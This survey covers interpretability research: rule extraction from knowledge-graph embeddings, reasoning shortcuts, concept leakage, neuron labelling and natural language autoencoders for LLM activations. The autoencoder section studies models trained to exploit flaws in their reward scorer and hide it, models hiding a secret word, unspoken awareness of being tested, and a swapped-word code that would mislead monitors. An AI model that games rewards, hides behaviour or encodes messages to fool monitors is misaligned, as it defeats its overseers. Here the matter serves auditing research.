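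With RESCAL and planted symmetric rules, making the whole system monotonic lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 94.27%, and 92% of the planted rules were sound. With DistMult and simple rules of the form "R(x, y) implies S(x, y)", accuracy fell from 89.87% to 85.05%, and 52% were sound. (These figures are for GNNs that take the largest value among the neighbours.)

The number of sound rules is a poor measure of what a network has learned, because every rule is sound for a network that predicts that every possible fact is true. In one test on NELLv1, with a small neural network as the scoring function, 970 of the 980 possible single-condition rules were sound. This system found every true fact in the test, but only 52% of the facts it predicted were true.

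The scoring function can also make the system follow unwanted rules. DistMult treats every relation as symmetric, so if a rule that concludes capitalOf(x, y) is sound, the same rule with the conclusion capitalOf(y, x) is also sound.

Rules that chain facts together raise a different problem, because a GNN can give different entities the same vector. Suppose a graph states that Anna comes from Lyon, Lyon lies in France, Ken comes from Osaka, and Osaka lies in Japan. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, every node starts with the same vector. France and Japan have surroundings of the same shape, so the GNN gives them identical final vectors, and the triples (Anna, comesFrom, France) and (Anna, comesFrom, Japan) must get the same score. The rule that a person from a city also comes from that city's country can therefore be sound for this system only if the system also predicts that Anna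 comes from Japan. Morris and colleagues prove more generally that, for monotonic GNNs that aggregate by taking the largest value, a chain rule can be sound only if it follows from a sound rule that does not require the two facts to share the middle entity. TransE avoids this problem because it gives France and Japan separate vectors, but it has no vector for a country added after training.

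## If a model is built around named concepts, do the concepts mean what their names say?

Often they don't. A designer can name a concept "pedestrian" and write correct traffic rules for it, and the model can still learn to apply that name to something else while making the right decisions. The rules are there from the start, so they don't have to be extracted from a trained network, but each name in them still has to be grounded, meaning tied to the thing it is supposed to name. Training on final answers alone often doesn't do this.

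### Fixed rules on top of a network

A neuro-symbolic predictor has two parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, takes an input such as a photograph and outputs probabilities for named concepts. An inference layer then applies rules that people wrote in advance to infer a label from the concepts. The standard test task is MNIST addition, where the input is a pair of handwritten digits, the concepts are their values C₁ and C₂, and the rule is Y = C₁ + C₂.

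DeepProbLog, one of the best-known predictors, finds the probability of a label y by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations c that lead to y. If the rules give every combination exactly one label, this is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x).

Suppose the extractor gives the first digit a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being a 5, and the second digit an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 4. The probability that the sum is 9 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The second product comes from reading the digits as 5 and 4, and it counts towards the answer in the same way as the first.

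The training data usually contain labels but no concept annotations, because annotating every concept in every picture is expensive. Training adjusts the extractor to maximize the probability of the correct labels (maximum likelihood). *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a predictor gets accurate labels that comply with the rules but grounds its concepts incorrectly.

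### Why more data may not help

Suppose a car must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A correct concept extractor reports a pedestrian when a photograph shows only a pedestrian. A second extractor reports a red light for those photographs and is otherwise identical. Both reports lead to "stop", so every photograph's label has the same probability under both extractors. Maximum likelihood can't distinguish them, even with more photographs, because each new one changes both likelihoods equally.

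Marconato and colleagues show in general that if the rules map several concept combinations to the same label, the labels don't identify the concept extractor, even with unlimited data. (The same thing happened with TransE, where rotating the vectors left every score unchanged.) The result assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn unintended concepts as well as the intended ones. Training may still find the intended concepts, but the objective doesn't favour them.

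Many readings can fit the same training data. Suppose the data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one extractor reads each handwritten digit separately. It can read the 4 as any digit a from 0 to 9 if it reads the 5 as 9 − a, and the 3 as any digit b from 0 to 5 if it reads the 2 as 5 − b. So 10 × 6 = 60 assignments get every sum right, but only one is intended. A million more handwritten copies of the same two sums would not rule out any of them. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would leave only the intended one. The first new sum fixes the 5, which fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2.

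New combinations can't always help. The traffic rule has two yes-or-no concepts and therefore four combinations:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Go |
| No | Yes | Stop |
| Yes | No | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | Stop |

Only the first combination, with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, leads to "go", so the extractor has to read it correctly. It can read each of the other three as itself or as either of the other two without changing the label, which gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that preserve every label. One is the intended mapping, another swaps pedestrians and red lights, and another reports both whenever either is present. The data already include all four combinations, so no new combination can rule out the unintended mappings.

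In general, if M combinations give the same label, that label multiplies the number of mappings that fit by M^M. For example, if the label is whether an odd number of three switches are on, each label has four combinations, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit.

Any DeepProbLog model that reaches maximum likelihood has learned the right concepts if each input determines its concepts, each combination of concepts determines one label, and only the intended mapping fits. It is therefore useful to count the mappings that fit before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program for this, countrss, as part of a set of tests called rsbench. The program considers only mappings that tie each predicted concept to a single true one. For the three switches, it finds 24 mappings, from six ways of reordering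 the switches times four ways of flipping none or two of them. With a single training example, the count rises to 192.

### Right labels, wrong concepts

Trained models do learn shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained three kinds of predictor on digit addition with every possible pair of digits in the data. Among models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the kind of predictor. The extractors in these models saw both digits at once, so they could, for example, report them in the wrong order without changing the sum. When the extractor had to process each digit separately, the share fell to zero.

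Separate processing is not enough when the data leave out some combinations. In a harder version of the task, the training set has only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, with both digits even or both odd. A model can then read a 4 as a 3 and an 8 as a 9 and still get the correct sum, 12. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores, out of 100, on this task and on two driving tasks with rules like the one above.

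| Task | Concept labels in training | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digit pairs, 2023 experiment | No | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd digit pairs, rsbench | No | 94 | 6 |
| Simulated traffic scenes, rsbench | No | 80 | 49 |
| Real driving scenes, 2023 experiment | No | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Real driving scenes, 2023 experiment | Yes | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The digit results are the clearest, because a model that adds digits well while misreading nearly all of them must be misreading them systematically. The driving results are harder to interpret, because some concepts are difficult to detect in a street scene whatever the training method. An extractor trained only on concept labels scored 60.3 on the real scenes, so the 21 points between that and 39.4 are a better measure of the lost accuracy than the gap between 39.4 and 100. For some driving decisions, DeepProbLog read every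 combination of concepts as the same one, which also suggests shortcuts.

### Rules that don't guide the predictions

A model can also ignore its rules when there is nothing to misread. *MARS* (DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues, 2024) used a knowledge graph of 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes, such as inflammation, to predict which processes a drug induces. The rules described possible mechanisms. In one, a drug raises the activity of a protein, which interacts with a second protein that takes part in the process.

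MARS trains a program to walk through the graph from a drug to a process. The program gets one reward for reaching a correct process and another if its path matches a rule. At first, most of its paths matched no rule and instead followed an association: if two drugs induce one process in common, the first probably also induces the second's other processes. Such a path doesn't explain how the drug works and is little use for a new compound with no recorded effects.

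To find the cause, DeLong and colleagues rewired the graph at random but kept the number of links at each node the same. The scores hardly changed, so the predictions depended largely on how many links each node had. The program was avoiding the dense web of protein interactions, where it tended to fail.

A rule can describe many of a model's paths even when the model can find them without it, as happened with an earlier system, PoLo. PoLo's rules included an association of this kind, and its developers took the frequent use of that rule as a sign that the rules were guiding the model. When DeLong and colleagues removed the rule and retrained PoLo, the same pattern was still the most common, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.431, compared with 0.402 in the original study.

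MARS learns how much weight to give each rule, whereas PoLo uses fixed weights. Learning the weights did not by itself prevent the shortcut on the full graph. MARS began to follow its rules after DeLong and colleagues cut the protein interactions from 86,786 to about 10,000. On this reduced graph, MARS had an MRR of 0.395 for all predictions and 0.535 for predictions that followed a rule, while PoLo had 0.387 and 0.198. PoLo's low MRR for predictions that followed a rule suggests that removing links was not enough by itself. MARS also recovered the documented mechanism for all 33 drug–process pairs that had one in the test set. DeLong and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether every path based on association is a shortcut, since no one has labelled the right reasoning for most drugs.

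### When someone changes the rules

A shortcut does no harm if people only need correct labels and the task stays the same. It becomes a problem when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose engineers move the car's concept extractor into an autonomous ambulance and add a rule that the ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The new rule is correct, but the extractor still reports pedestrians as red lights, as it did in the car. In an emergency, the inference layer therefore receives a report of a red light and no pedestrians, and the ambulance drives on towards the people in the road.

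rsbench includes a simulated version of this case. DeepProbLog's label F1 fell from 80 to 62 under the ambulance rules. Ordinary detection errors may account for part of this, since they too can matter more under a different rule.

Explanations can be wrong even when the rules don't change. If the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation may be a red light, even on a street with no traffic lights. Formal verification has the same weakness, because a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians only shows that it stops for whatever the learned "pedestrian" concept detects.

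### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model also predicts named concepts first, but it learns the step from concepts to label instead of using fixed rules. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes the two steps as

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ),

where g is the concept encoder and f is the classifier that turns the predicted concepts ĉ into a label. People supply concept labels to train g, much as they supplied masks for ZeroC's lines. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three ways to train the pair. Independent training fits f to the true concepts, sequential training fits g first and then fits f to its predictions, and joint training fits both at once.

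These labels don't prevent leakage, in which the model's predictions of the concepts carry information that the concepts themselves don't. In one test, the model had to use only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Both concepts are false for a 6 and for a 7, so they can't distinguish the two digits. The model still did much better than chance.

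This is possible because g outputs probabilities. Suppose a 7 gets 0.03 for "is a 3" and 0.01 for "is a 4", while a 6 gets 0.01 and 0.03. The classifier f can learn to answer "odd" whenever the first number is larger. An explanation based on the concepts would then wrongly attribute the answer for the 7 to the presence of a 3. Independent training gives f only the true yes-or-no values, so f can't learn this rule. Researchers have found leakage with both sequential and joint training.

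Rounding the probabilities to yes or no reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture more about the data than one might expect. Ten such concepts can divide the inputs into 1,024 groups. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also describes leakage through yes-or-no concepts as weaker but still present.

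More elaborate bottlenecks can make leakage worse. Concept embedding models give each concept a whole vector, which improves accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this can make them less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks, because the vectors have more room for extra information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The difference was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, with one training run each. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image, so its low leakage doesn't mean its concepts explain the label.

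Concept bottlenecks can also learn shortcuts, and learning f adds another source of error. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that learns whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. If "even" is 0 and "odd" is 1, subtracting the second from the first gives the right answer for all three kinds of training pair, but −1 for the missing one. A model can therefore have the right concepts and still learn the wrong rule, and concept labels can't rule this out because they don't constrain f. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods often failed to meet the conditions for recovering both the concepts and f, even with several remedies combined.

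Relational concept bottlenecks extend the design to graphs by predicting named concepts for pairs of entities as well as single ones, but the same ambiguity remains. For example, a model might be trained only on "sibling" labels and given the rule that siblings share a parent. If every pair of siblings in the data shares a mother, a "parent" concept that picks out only mothers is enough to predict every label correctly. The mistake would show up on half-siblings who share only a father.

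### What the remedies cost

The table compares remedies by how many of the 60 assignments for 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 would still fit with each one.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 |
| Reconstruct each image from the predicted digit | A second network | 36 |
| Also predict whether the first digit is larger | One more label per pair | 15 |
| Also predict the product | One more label per pair | 4 |
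| Label the 4s | Concept labels for one digit | 6 |
| Label the 4s and the 3s | Concept labels for two digits | 1 |
| Make the model aware of the ambiguity | Usually several extractors | 60 |

Reconstruction rules out assignments that give two different digits the same value, since the second network wouldn't have the information to redraw the right one. It can't rule out a consistent renaming, such as labeling 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Reconstruction is also much harder on real street scenes, where the model would have to redraw a pedestrian against a cluttered background.

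How much a second task helps depends on the task. In this example, adding the product still leaves four possible assignments, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues say that only the intended assignment remains. A few more pairs of digits can rule out the three unintended assignments. In their 2023 experiments, which used three pairs, DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.0 when it learned sums alone, 37.6 with products alone and 99.8 with both. The main difficulty is finding a second task that separates the right concepts and has labels.

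Concept labels address the problem most directly, but they can take a lot of human work. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misidentify the concepts in the rest. Vision-language models could reduce this work by supplying labels, although they sometimes get basic visual concepts wrong.

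Partial labels also gave uneven results. On the even and odd digit pairs, adding some concept labels left DeepProbLog's concept F1 at 0.1. Also adding a term that spreads predictions over all the digits raised it to 88.0, and then adding reconstruction raised it to 96.2. The semantic loss, a method that uses the rules as a penalty during training and lets a network predict the labels, reached only 47.2 with the same combination. A remedy that works for one design may not work for another, even on the same task.

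If the ambiguity can't be removed, a model's predictions can at least reflect it. A method called bears trains several extractors and rewards them for finding different concepts that fit the same labels. One might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging their predictions gives uncertain results for those two concepts and confident ones for green lights, which all the extractors label the same way. Five to ten extractors have been enough in practice.

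A single standard extractor often can't express this uncertainty, because it treats the concepts as independent. Suppose the label is whether two handwritten bits differ, and the picture shows 1 and 0. An aware model should give the intended reading, (1, 0), and the shortcut reading, (0, 1), a 50% chance each. But if each bit independently has a 50% chance of being 1, (1, 1) and (0, 0) get 25% each, and both lead to the wrong label. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones.

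Awareness can reduce the concept labelling needed, although it doesn't correct any concept itself. If the model's uncertainty is high for pedestrians and red lights but low for green lights, people can focus their labelling on the first two. This works better than using an ordinary predictor's uncertainty, because ordinary predictors tend to have high confidence even in the concepts they get wrong.

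## Can learned features be named after training, and how is a name tested?

Learned features can be named after training, but producing a name is much easier than showing that it is right. Researchers score concepts from a knowledge base against a vector, search for a logical combination of concepts that matches a neuron's activity, or train a language model to write a description. These methods nearly always return a name, even for a feature that corresponds to no human concept, so a name is weak evidence of what a feature represents until someone has tested it.

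### Scoring concepts from a knowledge base

In *Finding Interpretable Concept Spaces in Node Embeddings using Knowledge Bases*, Idahl, Khosla and Anand (2019) asked which human concepts the vectors of Wikipedia pages encode. Their graph had a node for each page and an edge for each hyperlink, and they used DeepWalk and LINE to compute the vectors from the links alone. They took the concept names from YAGO, a knowledge base that sorts Wikipedia's entities into a hierarchy, in which theoretical physicists are physicists and physicists are scientists.

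Their simpler method averages the vectors of a concept's known members and measures an entity's distance from that average. In an invented example, if theoretical physicists average (2, 1) and politicians (−1, 3), an entity at (1.5, 1) is 0.5 from the physicists' average and about 3.2 from the politicians', so "theoretical physicist" fits it better.

The other method first learns a linear transformation for each concept, which should draw the members together. It trains on sets of three entities, a member a, another member p and a non-member n, with the penalty

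max{d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0},

where d is the distance after the transformation. The margin m is larger for entities farther away in the hierarchy. For theoretical physicists, other physicists have a margin of 1 and other scientists a margin of 2.

For Albert Einstein, the simple distances ranked the right concepts only narrowly ahead of the wrong ones. The transformation widened this gap considerably for DeepWalk's vectors. For Donald Trump, one ranking put "leaders of organizations" first. YAGO doesn't list Trump under that concept, but it fits him, so a name that disagrees with the knowledge base isn't always wrong.

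A name can also be faithful to a vector but false of the entity the vector represents. Idahl and colleagues point out that Barack Obama's vector may lie close to those of scientists, because hyperlinks connect his page to the pages of other Nobel Prize winners. "Scientist" would then describe his vector faithfully even though he isn't one.

Idahl and colleagues found lower errors for narrow concepts such as theoretical physicists than for broad ones such as people. Jain and colleagues found the opposite for knowledge graph embeddings, where classifiers recognised broad classes easily and kinds of scientist poorly. The tests differ, since a classifier only has to draw a boundary around a class, while Idahl and colleagues' method has to gather the class's members in one place. Hyperlinks may also separate kinds of physicist better than birthplaces and citizenships do. Idahl and colleagues describe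 their evidence as anecdotal, as it covers few concepts and shows rankings for only two entities.

### Logical labels for neurons

An earlier method, NetDissect, names a neuron in an image network by comparing its activations with pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts and colours. It marks the pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and looks for the concept whose pixels match best. It scores each match by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure also used for ZeroC's masks. If NetDissect marks 100 pixels, 80 pixels show water and 60 are in both sets, the union has 120 pixels and the IoU is 60 / 120 = 0.5.

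Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let the label be a formula with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They had 1,105 concepts to combine. By the counting formula in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), three connectives give

3² × 1,105 × 1,104 × 1,103 ≈ 12 billion

formulas with three concepts each. Mu and Andreas therefore kept only the ten best formulas at each length and extended those, which doesn't guarantee finding the best one.

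NetDissect had labelled one neuron in a scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raised this to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields, but not football fields. Across all the neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still low. If a neuron and its label cover equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means that they share only 18% of them. Some of the improvement would occur even for a neuron that fired at random, because allowing longer formulas adds candidates without removing the short ones, so the best score can only rise.

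Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. Cammarata's retrained networks suggest that the 31% figure depends heavily on the architecture. Some of the meaningful neurons got odd labels. One was labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because it detects vertical rails, which nobody had outlined in the pictures. The label picks out roughly the right pixels, but a reader would be unlikely to guess the concept from it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to outline the concepts, which lets users add missing ones, but the labels then also depend on that model's mistakes.

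The labels also describe only a neuron's strongest activations, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each, which covers more of the neuron's behaviour but makes the description longer.

Concept induction draws on a much larger vocabulary. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used about two million classes from Wikipedia, arranged in a hierarchy, to label the 64 neurons of one layer in a scene classifier. For each neuron, the system receives a set P of images that activate it and a set N of images that don't. It then looks for a class expression that covers all of P and none of N. Thanks to the hierarchy, it can give the label "furniture" to a neuron that fires for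 chairs, tables and sofas. If no expression fits perfectly, the system ranks candidates by

coverage = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|,

where Z₁ contains the activating images that the expression covers and Z₂ the other images that it correctly leaves out. An expression that gets 18 of 20 activating images and 15 of 20 others right has a coverage of 33 / 40, or about 0.83.

The system's only information about each image is a list of the objects in it. If a neuron responds to bathroom tiles and the lists don't mention tiles, the label "toilet" could get high coverage because toilets and tiles appear in the same photographs. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats each label as a hypothesis to verify in a separate step. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*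 (2026) replaces the lists of objects with measurements of background patches, and labels neurons at three depths of the network.

The same search works for a graph neural network (GNN) if nodes take the place of pixels. In the network that Barceló and colleagues built by hand, one number is 1 exactly when a node has at least two blue neighbours, so that label would have an IoU of 1. For a trained GNN, the vocabulary has to include such facts about a node's surroundings, or the search will return a stand-in, as it did for vertical rails. A high IoU on one graph also falls well short of a sound rule, which has to hold on every graph. (GNNExplainer, a well-known tool, has a different purpose. It explains a GNN's predictions on a particular task and doesn't name its units.)

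### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can write a description without a fixed list of concepts. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way to train one for this without any correct descriptions to learn from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work with activations, the vectors that a language model computes at one layer for each token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of that model:

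1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a text z of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor reads only the text and outputs a vector AR(z), which should be as close as possible to h.

Training minimises the average squared distance ‖h − AR(z)‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

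FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several texts for the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that allow a better reconstruction. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text before each activation and guessed what a language model would be attending to at that point. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the style of the summaries,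 raised it to 0.6–0.8.

The descriptions also became more informative during training, though on one test the gain was only from 83% to 86%. Many of their claims about the text the model was reading were false, and the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description mentioned a specific chronicle that isn't in the passage. Claims were right more often when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

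The most convincing results are those Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked by another method. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. They searched the data and found such examples.

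They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes to the model. When they replaced a rabbit with a mouse in the description of a half-finished couplet, the rhyme changed to match about half the time. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the couplet because the edit didn't contain the answer.

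NLAs also helped in an auditing exercise. Researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. AI agents then had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded even without access to the training data. The technology site Noqta puts their success rate at 12–15%, compared with less than 3% for agents using other tools. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer named some of the flaws but not the idea that connects them.

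Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

### What a successful round trip shows

A good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it describes the activation accurately. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, using the example of a two-part description. The first part lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The word list may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second part with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to change the reconstructed vector.

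The same reasoning applies to tests of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The signs generally became less frequent when the prompts were more realistic, which shows that some internal state tracks the difference between more and less realistic prompts. But a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

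Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score can establish that the verbaliser and reconstructor use words as we do. Suppose the verbaliser always swapped "dog" and "cat", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions and the FVE would be unchanged, but a person reading the text would be misled about every dog and cat. Similarly, rotating all of TransE's vectors together leaves every score unchanged.

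The warm start and the penalty make a wholesale exchange unlikely in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which rules out a code hidden in the exact wording. It doesn't rule out an exchange of dogs and cats, because a paraphrase still mentions a dog wherever the original does. Comparing the description with the passage would reveal that exchange, but there is no passage to compare with a claim about what the model intends.

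A milder version of the problem does occur. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers warm-started an NLA on implausible statements. Its reconstruction score was nearly the same as a standard NLA's, but it made about a tenth as many plausible claims.

### Labels that fit by chance

Names found by training a classifier on vectors have a different weakness. With enough dimensions, a classifier can fit any labels at all. Suppose each of 150 entities has a vector of 200 numbers, and someone tosses a coin to label each entity +1 or −1. A linear classifier that reproduces the labels needs weights w such that

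eᵢ · w = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 150,

where eᵢ is an entity's vector and yᵢ its label. These are 150 equations in 200 unknowns. If the entities are in general position, meaning here that no vector is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a solution.

A linear classifier can fit any labelling of two entities at (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weights (1, −2) give the labels +1 and −1, and (−1, 2) gives the reverse. The weights (1, 0) label both +1, and (−1, 0) labels both −1. We therefore learn nothing about the entities from a perfect fit. More data helps only gradually. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that with 400 entities in 200 dimensions, a linear classifier can still fit half of all possible labellings.

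The usual remedy is to test the classifier on entities left out of its training. If the labels came from coin tosses, it will be right about half the time. Jain and colleagues tested their named axes for knowledge graphs this way. Researchers can also shuffle the real labels, repeat the whole procedure and compare the scores. This also works for searches through billions of formulas. A similar control replaced CLIP's descriptions with random words.

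Testing on unseen data isn't always enough, because a classifier can succeed by memorising individual words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for classifiers that predict grammatical properties from word vectors. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a classifier could predict the labels in new sentences only by memorising each word's label. If a classifier scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on the control task, much of its success with parts of speech may also come from memorising.

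The idea also applies to knowledge graphs. In the earlier example, a classifier for "born in Europe" might instead detect which club a footballer plays for. To check this, one could give each club a random label and train the same kind of classifier to predict the label of a player's club. If it were almost as accurate on new players as the birthplace classifier, clubs alone could account for the original result.

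Some tests are very hard for a name to fail. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs Provided by Humans and Generated from Neural Networks*, trained a network on handwritten digits to form 28 anonymous concepts, and matched these with 13 human ones such as "seven" and "curve". Matched concepts had an average similarity of 0.993, where 1 is perfect. But the matching has no minimum score, so every human concept is matched with a network concept, and training then moves the matched concepts' vectors closer together. When Li and Zhou varied the size and density of the human graph, the match usually remained very good. The high similarity therefore shows that the training worked, but is poor evidence that the network's concepts mean the same as the human concepts matched with them.

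### Changing the feature

A name can predict a feature's activity on new data and still miss what the feature does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" to a language model's output, but an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John". Besides checking whether a description predicts firing, Tigges and colleagues use it to write new inputs that should activate the neuron, and they compare neurons with random directions.

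To find out whether a model uses a feature as its name suggests, researchers have to change the feature and observe the output. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and found that they usually had to change many before a model got a fact wrong. So if switching off one neuron doesn't change the answer, the neuron's label may still be correct, because other neurons may supply the same fact.

Mu and Andreas changed the inputs instead. They pasted words or pieces of images into examples to activate particular neurons, and the models' answers changed in predictable ways. Some of the labels revealed shortcuts. In a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, one neuron fired if "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a label described a neuron in this model, the less accurate the model was when that neuron fired (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene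 classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31), so a well-fitting label does not by itself show that a feature is a good one.

To test methods that rank candidate names, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps the list of candidates fixed and replaces the model's internal state with another one. If the ranking doesn't change, the names come from the list and not from the model.

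### How written descriptions did in tests in 2026

Denamganaï tested whether a reader of an NLA's description can tell a true account from a false one that closely resembles it. For 96 conversations with the model Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a true account of each and then altered one or two details to make false ones. A judge, also a language model, ranked the accounts. Because a true account may look more natural even without evidence, Denamganaï compared each score with a floor, the score with shuffled evidence:

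gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

A score of 0.56 with a floor of 0.50 is a gain of 12%, which was the judge's gain for Qwen when it read the NLA's descriptions. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, it gained 92–100%. On the easier task of finding the right conversation among unrelated ones, readers of Qwen's activations and descriptions gained 58–74%. The descriptions therefore identify a conversation much better than they describe it, as we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

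Other tests were more favourable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The descriptions evidently conveyed information that the model had picked up but couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone, so this advantage may not extend to stronger models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's.

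Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. All their scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate. Doing this throughout training made them vague, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong.

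The hardest test is whether descriptions reveal why a model gave its answer. Both studies gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, repeated the questions without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer, and checked whether the descriptions showed this. Bazzani and Mossing saw no improvement from longer training or a better NLA, and suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results point to a different explanation, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A linear classifier could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

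## What does a failed translation mean for interpretability?

A translation between a model and a human description can fail because no short, faithful description exists, because nobody has found the one that exists, or because the description people have found is wrong. In an audit or a formal proof, a wrong description does the most damage, since people can at least notice when a description is missing. For someone trying to correct a model, it is usually worse if no short, faithful description exists.

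### Nothing to find, or a poor search?

When a search for a description of a network finds nothing, it is hard to know why, because for most networks nobody has proved that there was nothing to find. Standard R-GCNs are an exception. A proof showed that the trained models had no sound rules of the usual kind, so searching longer for such rules would be pointless.

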